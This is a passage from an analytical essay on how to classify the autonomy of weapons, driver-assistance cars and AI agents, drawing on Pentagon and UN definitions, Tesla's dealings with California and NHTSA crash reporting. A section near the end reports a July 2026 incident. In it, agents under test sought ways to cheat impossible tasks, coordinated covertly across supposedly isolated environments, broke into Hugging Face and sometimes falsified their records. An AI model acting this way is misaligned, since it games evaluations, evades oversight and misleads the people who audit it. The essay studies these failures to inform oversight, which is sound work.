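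### When approval should lower an agent's level

Human approval alone should not lower an agent's autonomy level. Otherwise, a company can move its agent from "high" to "low" on Liu and colleagues' scoring sheet by adding a prompt that a clerk answers without reading. The Pentagon's categories have the same weakness, because an operator can select a target from a machine's list in a few seconds and the weapon still counts as semi-autonomous.

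Even careless approval has some value. It identifies a responsible person and slows the agent down, and a clerk who catches a quarter of the errors is better than no clerk. If regulators gave no credit for approval, companies might stop asking for it. These are good reasons to keep the prompt and record who answered it, but not to assign the agent a lower autonomy level. People examine an agent less closely when its level is lower because they assume somebody is checking its actions, and a click doesn't show that the clerk checked.

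Approval should lower an agent's autonomy level if the person approves a particular action, sees evidence that the agent didn't write, has time to read it, can refuse without being punished, and catches enough planted errors. The number they need to catch depends on how much harm an error could do. A retailer might accept a clerk who misses a third of the wrong $20 refunds, but nobody should accept that miss rate from an officer reviewing air strikes. Few reviewers could meet a demanding standard on hundreds of actions a day, so companies would have to reserve human approval for the small number of expensive or irreversible actions, where it is also most likely to work.

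The lower level would also need an expiry date and a limit on the reviewer's workload. Anthropic's testers caught far fewer planted commands late in a session than early on, so a reviewer's result from the first few minutes of a shift may not hold for the rest of the day.

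## Capability, settings or the maker's intent

A refund agent is less autonomous when a clerk has to check every refund, but only while the permission prompt is on. The retailer can switch the prompt off in a few seconds, and the agent will then pay customers by itself, using the same model and tools. An auditor could classify the agent by what it can do, by how the retailer has set it up, or by what its developer says it is for, and these three classifications may well differ.

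A capability test classifies a system by what it can do, a configured-use test by how people have set it up and what they permit it to do, and a design-intent test by what its maker says it is meant to do.

| Test | Weapons | Software and cars |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon; the UN characterisation | Mitchell and colleagues' levels; most of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy grades |
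| Configured use | The Pentagon's rules for commanders | Liu and colleagues' scoring sheet; ExxonMobil's permission levels |
| Design intent | The Pentagon's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon | Feng and colleagues' user roles; the motor industry's levels |

### The word "intended" in the American definition

The Pentagon appears in all three rows, partly because its definition of an autonomous weapon depends on the word "can" and its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on "is intended to". Readers easily miss the difference. When Just Security quotes the semi-autonomous definition, it leaves out "is intended to" and describes the weapon as one that "can" engage only selected targets.

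That small change turns a test of design intent into a test of capability, and would reclassify many weapons. Armed forces have used homing missiles that lock on after launch for decades. Such a missile can hit a tank that nobody chose, so it would fail the reworded definition. The word "intended" keeps these missiles out of the senior review.

The directive doesn't specify whose intention counts. It could be the manufacturer's, the programme office's or the commander's. But a stated intention isn't enough for the Department of Defense. A weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes generally needs the senior review, even if the programme office promises to use the semi-autonomous mode most of the time. Commanders must also use each weapon consistently with its approval as autonomous or semi-autonomous, which makes the intended use a binding commitment, recorded in advance.

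A programme office could still argue that an autonomous mode in a drone's software doesn't count if nobody plans to use it, because the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on how they "are intended to function". The drone would then be exempt from the review, even though the mode is installed.

### Three drones

Anduril's Altius drone gets a different label under each test. According to Just Security, Altius drones connected to the company's Lattice software can recognise and track targets by themselves and coordinate attacks as a swarm, so they could plausibly count as autonomous by some measures. The drone would be operator-supervised if classified by Anduril's "on the loop" marketing, and semi-autonomous in use if crews approve every engagement.

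Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, a drone made by the American company AeroVironment, could chase a selected target after losing their radio link, although operators flew them for most of the flight and gave up control only for the final dive. Just Security uses the drone as an example of a weapon that could do more than its operators let it do. That is true of its steering, but pursuing a target somebody has selected is different from selecting one, so those versions were semi-autonomous under all three tests. A capability test has to measure the ability to select targets, or it will count any weapon with a sophisticated autopilot as autonomous.

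The Kargu-2 is a small armed quadcopter made by the Turkish company STM. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces allied with Libya's government had attacked convoys and retreating troops the year before. The panel called the Kargu-2 a lethal autonomous weapon and wrote that its users had programmed it to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel listed both the Kargu-2 and ordinary armed drones as possible attackers, so its report doesn't establish which of them hit anyone. Some analysts concluded that the Kargu-2 had been fully autonomous. STM disputes this. According to Just Security, the company says a human operator is meant to carry out every precision strike.

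| | Capability | Configured use | Design intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altius | Plausibly autonomous | Semi-autonomous, if the operator approves each engagement | Operator-supervised, going by the marketing |
| Switchblade 600, earlier versions | Semi-autonomous | Semi-autonomous | Semi-autonomous |
| Kargu-2 in Libya | Autonomous, if the panel is right | Unknown | Semi-autonomous, according to STM |

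The missing data link, which people on both sides of the Kargu-2 dispute have tended to treat as the main issue, matters for supervision because nobody can call off a drone they can't reach. But it doesn't show whether an operator or the drone chose the target. If an operator picked out a particular truck and the link then dropped, the Kargu-2 did what the Switchblade did. If the crew sent it to look for trucks, it was closer to the Harpy.

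An inspector could settle the capability question by flying a Kargu-2 over a field with several vehicles in view, cutting the link before any is selected, and seeing whether the drone selects one itself. The configured-use question is much harder to answer because it depends on what a crew in Libya set a drone to do in 2020, and no public log records that. The design-intent test requires only reading STM's description of its product. It is the easiest of the three tests but also the least informative, because STM doesn't fly the drones. A Pentagon official can order American crews to follow written intentions, but a manufacturer has no such authority over a foreign army that has bought its product.

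### The levels of driving automation

The motor industry also uses a design-intent test, and the label a vehicle receives affects both its sales and its regulation. The standard J3016, first published in 2014 by the engineering standards body SAE International, defines six levels of driving automation.

| Level | What the car does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or momentary help at most | Drives |
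| 1 | Steers or controls its speed | Does the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls its speed | Watches the road throughout and deals with whatever the car misses |
| 3 | Does all the driving in certain conditions | Takes over when the car asks |
| 4 | Does all the driving in certain conditions, and stops safely by itself if something goes wrong | Nothing, in those conditions |
| 5 | Does all the driving anywhere a person could drive | Nothing |

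Most of the legal consequences begin between Levels 2 and 3. A passenger might not be able to tell a Level 2 car from a Level 3 car, since both may turn corners, change lanes and stop at red lights, but the driver of the Level 2 car is responsible for watching the road.

Under J3016, the manufacturer assigns the level according to what it designed the feature to do, without any measurement. A prototype that its maker is developing to drive itself at Level 4 is therefore already Level 4 during testing, even with an employee behind the wheel ready to take over, because the finished car is meant to work without one.

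A manufacturer can't claim a high level of automation without the ability to back it up, since a car sold as Level 4 has to drive without its driver's help and will soon crash if it can't. A low level is much easier to claim, because almost any car can be classed as Level 2 if its maker tells the driver to keep watching.

### What Tesla told California

Tesla sold a package called "Full Self-Driving", and in late 2020 it began testing a version that could handle city streets. California requires permits for autonomous vehicles, and its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had been asking Tesla about the technology since late 2019. Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021) describes the company's answers, which the transparency website PlainSite had obtained.

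In November 2020 Tesla wrote that the software was "not capable of recognizing or responding" to many things, including emergency vehicles, construction zones, debris and bad weather. In a December letter it added that the feature would remain Level 2 even after its full release to customers. The December statement mattered more because J3016 classifies a prototype by its intended final form. If Tesla had been testing an early version of a self-driving car, the feature could have counted as Level 4 from the start. According to Electrek, Tesla also wrote in the December letter that "true autonomous features" would come at a later stage of development.

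Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, was meanwhile predicting Level 5 by the end of the year. The DMV asked about this on a call in March 2021. According to a memo of the call that the California DMV (2021) later released, a Tesla engineer told officials that Musk's tweet "does not match engineering reality" and that Tesla was at Level 2. A company can evidently have more than one intention at a time, since Musk described one to the public and the lawyers described another to the regulator. J3016 has no rule for choosing between them.

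The memo also shows that Tesla's engineers treated the level as measurable. They told the California DMV that to reach higher levels, the cars would need to drive one or two million miles for each time a driver had to step in, which is a demanding test of capability. In April the DMV wrote back that Tesla would seek permits if it developed features at Level 3 or above.

Tesla therefore didn't need an autonomous-vehicle permit for the pilot, which by March had 824 cars in 37 states, including 71 driven by people who didn't work for Tesla. Companies that test under California's permits report their autonomous test mileage and the occasions when drivers take over, but Tesla didn't have to report either for the pilot. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) counts more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025. Tesla reported none for that period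 and has reported 562 since 2016, according to CBT News. Tesla said the city-streets pilot alone had covered more than 153,000 miles across the country by March 2021.

Accusing Tesla of lying about the level would be unfair. A car that can't recognise a fire engine needs an attentive driver, and the company said so. The permit rules were for cars that don't need one. A Level 2 label also makes clear who is responsible for the driving, which is useful after a crash.

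Tesla's list of failures counted in its favour, because the worse the software was at seeing hazards, the stronger the case that it wasn't autonomous and needed no permit. Those same failures made it dangerous if the driver looked away. Norway raised a similar worry at the UN, that weapons which are bad at identifying their targets would escape the characterisation. California's statute describes autonomous technology by its capability to drive without a person's control or monitoring, and the DMV's regulations connect this to the SAE levels. In January 2022, after videos of dangerous driving, the DMV said it was "revisiting" its view and would require permits if the feature's capabilities met the legal definition (Hawkins, *California is ‘revisiting’ Tesla’s Full Self-Driving beta in light of ‘dangerous’ videos*).

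The feature was still at Level 2 four years later. In March 2026 an official at California's Public Utilities Commission, which regulates ride services, said that Tesla's "robotaxi" business in the San Francisco area was not an autonomous vehicle service. Electrek (2026) reports that the commission classes it as a chauffeur service and that it is not subject to any of the safety reporting required of Waymo and Zoox, which run driverless taxis. The terms in Tesla's app, quoted in EVXL's *Tesla’s California “Robotaxi” Is a Limo Service, State Regulator Confirms* (2026), also specify a safety driver for every ride in California.

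California had more success with the name than with the level. In December 2025 the DMV adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's marketing was misleading. The judge called the name "Full Self-Driving" "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual", according to Electrek. *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (California DMV, 2026) records that Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to that name, and that it dropped "Autopilot" from its California marketing in time to avoid a 30-day suspension of its dealer licence. Tesla also sued to overturn the ruling (heise online, *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*). In October 2026 it renamed the feature "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe after German objections, but the American name hasn't changed (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*).

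The ruling came more than four years after the first advertisements at issue, but the case shows that a regulator can hold a maker to one account of its intentions. A company can't tell customers that its product needs no supervision if it tells the authorities that the product needs constant supervision.

Tesla's newest car, the Cybercab, is harder to argue about because it has no steering wheel or pedals, so nobody sitting in it can do the supervising that Level 2 requires. That design is better evidence of Tesla's intent than a letter from its lawyers could be. Digital Journal's *Tesla opens Cybercab sales to 'select customers'* (2026) reports that the car already carries passengers in some American cities.

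### The last second before a crash

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, wanted to find out whether Tesla's Autopilot was contributing to crashes, so it needed to know when Autopilot was driving.

NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) examined 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot hit emergency or road maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than one second before the first impact. In the crashes with video, the driver could have seen the scene ahead for an average of eight seconds before impact.

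In all 11 crashes for which NHTSA had detailed data, the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel, so the drivers weren't obviously breaking the rules. Yet none of them took evasive action between two and five seconds before impact. In four cases the car had given the driver no alert during that stretch of Autopilot use. A driver could pass the car's check without watching the road, much as a clerk can click "approve" without reading the order.

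NHTSA didn't find that Tesla had programmed Autopilot to switch off before a crash to avoid blame, though some people took the one-second figure as evidence of this. A system that detects too late that it can't handle the situation would produce the same figure, as would drivers who grab the wheel or brake at the last moment. In its published safety statistics, Tesla counted a crash against Autopilot if the system had been on within five seconds of the impact, so switching off one second before wouldn't have improved them.

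Whatever the cause, the finding shows that if a rule counted only systems running at the moment of impact, a company could truthfully report that Autopilot was off even if it had been on just before. NHTSA had avoided this problem a year earlier with its June 2021 order, which requires companies to report certain serious crashes if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand, as Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements* explains.

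The rule is hard to game mainly because it depends on the car's record of when the system was on, not on how Tesla describes Autopilot. The window is also far longer than any last-moment handover. To escape it, a company would have to make its system give up control half a minute before every crash, and a system that could predict a crash that early could avoid it.

The order also covers both Level 2 systems and automated driving systems, which are Level 3 and above. This helped when NHTSA found that companies had mislabelled some systems in each direction. If the order had covered only the higher levels, crashes involving automated driving systems mislabelled as Level 2 would have been missing from the record. Because it covered both, NHTSA could correct the labels afterwards.

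An amendment that took effect in June 2025 kept the 30-second test but eased several requirements. Companies no longer have to report a Level 2 crash merely because the car needed towing, which gives makers slightly more reason to label a system Level 2. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* criticised this change. In May 2026 NHTSA asked for approval to reinstate the data collection for three more years, according to its *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*.

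A look-back window will include crashes that had nothing to do with the automation, such as one in which a driver switched it off and ran a red light 25 seconds later. That is tolerable when the only consequence is a report that investigators can set aside, but the window would be a poor way to decide who pays for the damage.

A window also can't help with crashes the company never hears about. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), which closed the investigation, found that, for the most part, Tesla received crash data from its cars only when an airbag or similar device had fired. Airbags deploy in 18% of police-reported crashes in the United States.

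The same document shows more generally that a product's design can allow uses its maker says it doesn't intend. NHTSA had by then reviewed 956 crashes. In 211 of them, the front of a Tesla hit something in its path, and 14 people died in those crashes. Tesla had always said that drivers must supervise Autopilot, but NHTSA concluded that Tesla had combined a weak system for keeping drivers engaged with "permissive operating capabilities". Tesla recalled the cars in December 2023 to add stronger controls. In its 2022 report, NHTSA had already pointed out that a product can be defective even when people misuse it, if the design makes the misuse foreseeable.

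An investigator should probably judge any maker's stated intention by whether the design makes the intended use likely. If a product is meant to have an attentive supervisor but works just as smoothly without one, many people will use it without one.

### Agents that change category in seconds

A user can change an AI agent's level of autonomy during a conversation, whereas a car maker needs years to develop a Level 4 car. Coding agents commonly offer one mode in which they ask before every edit or command and another in which they ask about almost nothing, with the same model and tools in both. Feng and colleagues regard the choice of level as a design decision by the developer, but a developer who ships a product with both modes leaves much of that decision to the user.

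The strongest argument for classifying agents by capability is that nobody can escape the label by changing a setting. Regulators can also apply the label before the product goes on sale. Capability matters even under a cautious setting, because a tired clerk or an intruder may switch off the approval prompt. The UN group chose "capable of" partly for reasons like these.

But almost every strong agent would then be in the same class, because an agent that can write and run programs could, if allowed, work through an inbox or a code base without stopping. A hobbyist's coding assistant would get the same label as a bank's payment agent, and reviewers would have the same problem they would have had with every guided missile. The retailer's agent would also stay in the same class with the permission prompt turned on, so the classification would give the retailer no reason to pay a clerk to answer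 it.

Capability is also hard to measure. An agent may fail a test because the testers gave it poor instructions, then pass with better ones. Tesla's letter to California shows the risk of giving a system a lower label because it fails. An agent that often mistakes one customer for another would be rated less capable of running alone, but that wouldn't make it safer for a retailer to use.

Classifying by settings solves the problem of how to credit human checks. The refund agent should get a lower autonomy level when the prompt is on and a clerk really checks, but not when the prompt is off. Two auditors who looked at the same screen at the same time would assign the same level.

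They might disagree if one came back later. Suppose the clerk works from nine to five on weekdays with the prompt on and approves 120 refunds an hour, or 4,800 a week. On Friday at five the clerk turns the prompt off, and the agent pays 200 refunds an hour until Monday at nine. Over those 64 hours it pays 12,800 refunds that nobody approved, 73% of the week's total. An auditor who visited during office hours would always find the prompt on.

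A label based on the developer's intent would stay the same when users changed the settings. It would also tell buyers what the developer has tested and will support. But the developer could follow Tesla's example by stating in the manual that a person must review every payment, and then putting a "don't ask again" button on the first prompt. The agent would still be labeled as supervised after a user had turned off the review. Under NHTSA's standard for cars, the button would count against the developer because it is foreseeable that people would press it.

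### Labelling the deployment

A better approach is to label each deployment instead of the product, and to record both the setting in use and the highest setting its users can reach by themselves. Suppose two retailers buy the same refund agent and both run it with the prompt on.

| | First retailer | Second retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Setting in use | The clerk approves every payment | The clerk approves every payment |
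| Highest setting the clerk can reach | No approval, after one click | Every payment still needs approval |
| Who can raise it further | Nobody needs to | Two managers together, after a day's wait |

The capability test, the design-intent test and a check of today's settings all classify these deployments the same way. Yet a clerk at the first retailer could let the agent run unsupervised, while the second retailer has installed a lock that prevents this. The second retailer would benefit from its lock if the rules took account of the highest reachable setting, but not under a pure capability label.

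The Pentagon already does something like this when it sends a weapon with both kinds of mode to senior review, but its exemption depends only on the modes that people intend to use. For agents, a mode that users can switch on should count whether or not anyone plans to use it. Feng and colleagues' certificates would have a similar effect, since they would state the maximum level at which an agent may operate. An agent with a switch for skipping approvals presumably couldn't get a certificate for a lower level than it reaches with the switch on.

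Before the agent goes live, the retailer could test it in the highest setting that users can reach, because somebody will probably use that setting eventually. The setting in use could then determine how many clerks the retailer needs and how often it tests them with planted errors.

For accident reports, the log of past settings matters more than either label. A retailer, or the agent's own software, could hand control back to the clerk just before a step that was likely to go wrong, and the failure would then look like the clerk's. NHTSA's solution also applies to agents, but 30 seconds is too short, because a bad refund may not come to light until the customer's next bank statement. A reporting rule for agents could instead count any incident in which the agent had acted without approval at any point in the task. Like the rule for cars, this would include some mistakes that people made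 by themselves.

"Reachable" has no natural limit, however. Any company can reach any setting if enough of its managers agree or if it asks the developer for a different version, so recording the highest reachable setting would put every strong agent back in the top class. The limit has to be somewhat arbitrary. For instance, a setting could count as reachable if the people who normally run the agent can switch it on within a day without anyone else's consent. Companies would build locks that only just satisfy this rule. But unlike a sentence in a manual, a lock that two managers must open is a real obstacle, even if the company installed it only to get a better label.

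The record could still become wrong without anyone at the retailer changing a setting. The developer might add a mode in an overnight update, as Tesla does when it sends new driving software to cars over wifi. The record would need to name the software version and lapse when an update adds a mode. The agent might also be able to edit the file that holds its own permissions. In that case, the retailer should record the highest setting the agent can reach, rather than the highest the clerk can reach.

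## Where one system ends and another begins

A label has to apply to a particular system, such as a drone, a car or one retailer's agent. But an attack or a refund can pass through several systems that each have a narrow job. In an attack, a camera picks up a vehicle, one program identifies it, another ranks it as a target, and a missile flies to the coordinates it receives. If no person makes any of these choices, the chain has selected and engaged a target by itself, although no single part did both. An inspector who examined each part separately might not find an autonomous weapon.

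A loose boundary, by contrast, takes in too much. If everything that contributes to an attack is part of the weapon, the weapon includes satellites, maps and radar databases that armed forces also use for many other purposes. In the refund agent's case, the retailer's email service and order database would become parts of an autonomous payment system.

### From "functionally integrated" to "operating together"

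The UN group argued about this boundary for well over a year. In March 2025 its draft referred to an "integrated combination" of weapons and components. Sierra Leone's delegate worried that this would exclude weapons whose parts were in different places, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *2nd Meeting* (2025). Israel's delegate wanted the text to stay focused on weapon systems and not treat their technological components as a separate subject.

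Later drafts used "functionally integrated", and the final text refers to a combination "operating together". Aurel Sari explains the difference in EJIL: Talk! with the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station isn't functionally integrated with it, but the two could well be said to operate together.

According to the United Nations transcript, In den Bosch had said that the new phrase meant the same as the old one, and some delegates evidently agreed. New Zealand's delegate had said that "functionally integrated" mattered because it meant the parts operate together to identify, select and engage. Britain's delegate preferred the new phrase because the old one had no agreed definition. In den Bosch explained several other terms in the paragraph in a closing statement on September 4, but not this phrase.

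Sari has good reason to doubt that the meaning is unchanged. In a loose network of sensors and weapons, one sensor may find the target in the morning and another in the afternoon, so it may not be possible to list the parts of the "system" in advance. And because the text covers whatever is *capable* of identifying, selecting and engaging, a literal reader could include a sensor because it might feed into an attack. States that have joined the first Additional Protocol must check under Article 36 whether new weapons are lawful, so on this reading they might have to review equipment that isn't a weapon. Sari finds it unclear whether the group intended this.

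The older wording had a weakness too, at least if "functionally integrated" meant "necessary". Suppose a missile battery can take its targets from any of three radars. If it loses one, it can use the others, so no single radar is necessary, but without any radar it can't find targets. A better test is whether a part's output can change which target the weapon attacks. A radar's output can do this, while a weather report is usually just used to correct the aim.

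### Software that only advises

Decision-support systems, which propose targets or actions and leave the final step to someone else, are the largest gap in the weapons definitions. Researchers at SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies conflict and arms control, concluded that an earlier UN draft would not cover them. The draft dealt with weapons that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, and a person who orders a strike proposed by software has intervened. The 2026 wording doesn't cover decision-support systems either.

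The status of software that advises a weapon instead of a person is less clear. According to the United Nations transcript, Australia's delegate said in August that the text was not meant to cover decision-support systems that supply information to an autonomous weapon. The text might still cover them under Sari's literal reading of "operating together".

States had a practical reason for excluding systems that advise people. SIPRI warned that bringing decision support into the talks could reopen the whole characterisation and send the group "back to square one". There is also a reasonable argument in principle, because staff officers have always proposed targets, and a rule covering all their tools would include maps and spreadsheets. But the exclusion depends on a person making a real decision. If the officers who described Lavender were right about their twenty-second checks, the software's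 output largely determined the choice, yet the software remained outside the definition.

### AI-assisted targeting in Iran

Such software has had its largest reported use so far in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* says the first day's total of more than 1,000 targets was ten times what was possible before Palantir's Maven Smart System existed. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

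Maven combines many sources of intelligence on one map. By 2024, US Central Command's version drew on 179 sources, according to CSIS. Image-recognition software draws a yellow box around each possible target in satellite or drone video. In the Pentagon's demonstrations, a user picks one, compares the forces that could strike it, and orders the strike without leaving the program. Klare adds that the system can compile target lists by category, rank them, and produce new lists within minutes of processing the damage reports.

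Outsiders know much less about how officers used these functions in Iran. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) cautioned in March that the extent of their use was unclear. Officers are supposed to review every target before a strike, but no public record shows how long they spent or what they looked at.

Supporters of Maven can argue that it gives people more time to think. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the project, told an interviewer that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. According to CSIS, about 20 people using Maven in exercises matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000 people.

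Whether people check more carefully depends on how commanders use the time they save. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, said armed forces were using these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. Other former officials said the software had largely worked as programmed, but the people behind it may have been unable to keep up. If commanders use all the saved time for extra targets, each target gets no more attention than before, and there are far fewer people who might notice a mistake.

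On the first day of the war, an American cruise missile hit a primary school in the city of Minab, killing more than 170 people, most of them children. Klare writes that it is unclear whether AI played a role. Central Command's preliminary assessment found that intelligence maps did not show that the site, once part of a military base, had long been a school. By Klare's account, the assessment also found that the site had ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate supervision. But officials told the New York Times that the cause was probably human error, not new technology.

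On either account, the error existed before anyone launched the missile, which presumably hit the building it was aimed at. An outdated map is only a database, but unlike the weather report, it can change which building the missile hits. A system boundary drawn around the missile alone would leave out the part that failed.

Suppose a commander replaced the user's choice of target with a rule that accepts every detection above a certain confidence score. The detector would still only detect and the missile would still only fly where it was sent, but the chain as a whole would now choose its own targets. Just Security notes that autonomy may in future lie mainly in a "mesh" of connected platforms, which would make definitions written for a single weapon system harder to apply. It also finds no clear place in the Pentagon's categories for "agentic warfare", the company Scale AI's term for AI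 that plans and carries out several steps of an operation.

### Agents that manage other agents

Software developers already build chains like this. In a common design, an orchestrating agent splits a job into pieces and gives each piece to a sub-agent. Osmani describes manager agents that start work when a new task arrives, hand it to helpers, check the results, retry what failed, and involve a person only in decisions that require one. Some users may already run hundreds or thousands of agents this way. Some agents exist only to approve the actions that other agents propose.

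Osmani argues that one ladder of levels can't describe such an arrangement. He proposes one scale for how much a single agent does by itself and another for how many agents are running and who coordinates them. A team could then score low on the first and high on the second. That distinction is useful, but he intends the scales to help programmers decide how to work, and a high coordination score doesn't show whether a person chose what the team did.

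A retailer could exploit this by splitting the refund agent into three parts: a reader that turns each complaint into a short case file, a judge that marks the file "refund" or "no refund", and a payer that pays every case marked "refund". The grades below are from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy scale.

| Part | Chooses who gets money? | Pays? | Likely grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | No | No | A.1: does one task |
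| Judge | Yes | No | A.1: does one task |
| Payer | No | Yes | A.0: does only what it is told |
| All three together | Yes | Yes | A.4: does everything alone in certain circumstances |

A customer writes that a lamp arrived broken. The reader finds the order, the judge marks it for a refund, and the payer sends $80. Nobody at the retailer has seen the complaint. Yet the retailer could truthfully tell an auditor that the judge has no access to money and that the payer has no discretion.

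Some scales are harder to exploit this way than others. The payer should score high on Liu and colleagues' scoring sheet, because nobody oversees its payments. The retailer would probably reply that the payer is ordinary payment software, not an agent, which is fair if it contains no AI model. Feng and colleagues' levels are easier to exploit, because the judge could count as the payer's user and direct every payment, which would put the payer at L1.

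Splitting the agent also makes its accuracy harder to judge. If each of the three parts handles 98% of cases correctly, their errors are independent, and no part catches another's mistake, the whole chain gets only about 94% right (0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98), or about 59 errors in 1,000 cases, compared with 20 for any one part. A fourth agent to approve the judge's decisions could be well worth adding because it might catch many of these errors, but it wouldn't change whether a person chose the payees.

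### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, worked on the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

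OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them isolated from one another. Many of the agents that caused the trouble had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. While looking for ways to cheat, they found traces of other agents in a service they all used, and set up a message board there. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it over five days, and about 700 later joined the attack. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored.

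The agents worked together rather than simply making the same mistake 700 times. METR found that they reached milestones none could have reached alone, partly because some put their own tasks at risk by running experiments to inform the rest. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and many recipients passed work on to others. Work that began with this agent had reached nine of the 30 agents in a random sample.

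The agents worked without anyone approving their steps, so each would probably have been labelled at or near the top of most autonomy scales. Those labels would have been correct, but they would have described each agent separately, and none would have indicated that the 1,200 agents could form an organisation. The labels would also have relied on the test environment being isolated. Feng and colleagues thought the highest level might be acceptable in a sealed test environment, and OpenAI's staff believed theirs was sealed.

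This was largely a security failure, and better isolation would do more to fix it than better labels, since no label would have stopped the attack. But anyone who gives an agent a lower risk rating because it works alone should first test whether it can reach other agents.

### Classifying the path instead of the parts

One remedy is to classify the path from a person's last real choice to the outside effect, however many parts lie between them. A choice is real only if the person examined what they were approving and could have refused. If a clerk approves a refund without reading the order, the path starts earlier, with whoever last made a real choice.

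| Case | Last real choice | What happens after it without a person |
|---|---|---|
| Three-part refund agent, no clerk | A manager switches it on in January | Reading, judging and paying, for months |
| The same, and a clerk checks each case | The clerk approves one refund | One payment |
| The same, but the clerk clicks without reading | The manager in January | Reading, judging and paying, for months |
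| Maven, and an officer examines the target | The officer orders the strike | The weapon's flight |
| Maven, and an officer accepts it unseen | Whoever approved the criteria for the list | The choice of target, and the flight |
| The July break-in | Staff start the tests on July 8 | Everything up to the attack, which began on July 11 |

Classifying the path removes the advantage of splitting an agent, because the retailer's path is the same length whether it runs through one program or three. It also means the weather station wouldn't need a label or a legal review of its own, although it would appear in the record of any attack that used its data.

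The drawback is that people often need a classification before anything has happened, and this method is more dependable for investigating accidents than for preventing them. In the networks Sari describes, the route from sensor to weapon can differ each time. A reviewer would have to ask which routes the network allows and rate the one with the least human choice, much as a retailer should record the highest setting its clerks can reach. Even that would not have worked for the July break-in. A diagram drawn on July 7 would have shown thousands of separate paths, and the one that mattered ran through a connection nobody knew about.

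A long path isn't necessarily dangerous, either. Payroll software may pay thousands of people for months after a person last made a decision about it. Regulators would still need to consider how much harm the effect could do and whether anyone could stop it in time.

### Keeping the records

To make a path traceable, every part has to record what it received, what it passed on, when, and which person's decision it was acting under. If the three-part refund agent pays 200 refunds an hour and each part makes one record per refund, that is 600 records an hour, or 14,400 a day, which would cost very little to store. The records should point to the customer's complaint and bank details instead of copying them, because copies would create three new places where those details could leak.

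Osmani recommends starting each agent run with a written "contract" that sets out the agent's goal, scope, permissions, stopping condition and budget, and who should step in if something goes wrong. If an orchestrating agent had to attach the contract to every piece of work it handed out, each sub-agent's records would be traceable to a person. But the contract shows only what somebody authorised, so an investigator would still need the logs to find out what the agents did.

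Reading the logs is the expensive part. The METR investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used roughly $400,000 worth of free credits for running AI models. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also found that in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, the agents had falsified some of the record, though only on a small scale. Logs therefore need to be stored where the agents can't change them. It also helps if the parts on both sides of a hand-off record it separately, because a false entry in one record will then conflict with the other record.

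### When several firms supply the parts

The records are harder to assemble if three different companies supply the systems that read the case, judge it and pay the refund. The companies may use different numbers for the same case and delete their logs on different schedules. After a wrong refund, each could accurately say that its product only summarises, only recommends or only pays.

The retailer should be responsible for classifying the whole path, because it decided to connect the parts and is the only one that can put a clerk between them. But it can do this only with the suppliers' help, because a supplier that replaces the judge's model may change who gets refunds without the retailer knowing. Contracts would have to require suppliers to use a shared case number, keep their logs for an agreed time and give notice of changes. A large retailer could insist on these terms, but a small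 shop that buys all three products online could not, so a regulator might have to impose them on the suppliers.

If a supplier keeps the required records and gives proper notice, it seems fair to hold the supplier responsible only for its own part. The retailer would then bear the loss when every part works as described but the combination still pays the wrong people. That gives the retailer a reason to test the whole chain before switching it on.

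Maven has a similar division of labour. CSIS describes Palantir as the main integrator, with Anthropic supplying the language model and a government agency producing image-recognition software. Palantir has shown Maven taking in detections from another company's AI and passing them to an agent that can analyse them. A language model that summarises intelligence or ranks targets doesn't fire anything. Anthropic's terms of service ruled out contributing to a fully autonomous weapon, but to tell whether its model was doing so, the company would have had to know what happened after the model produced its answer. Maven runs on classified networks, where a supplier may have no way to find out.
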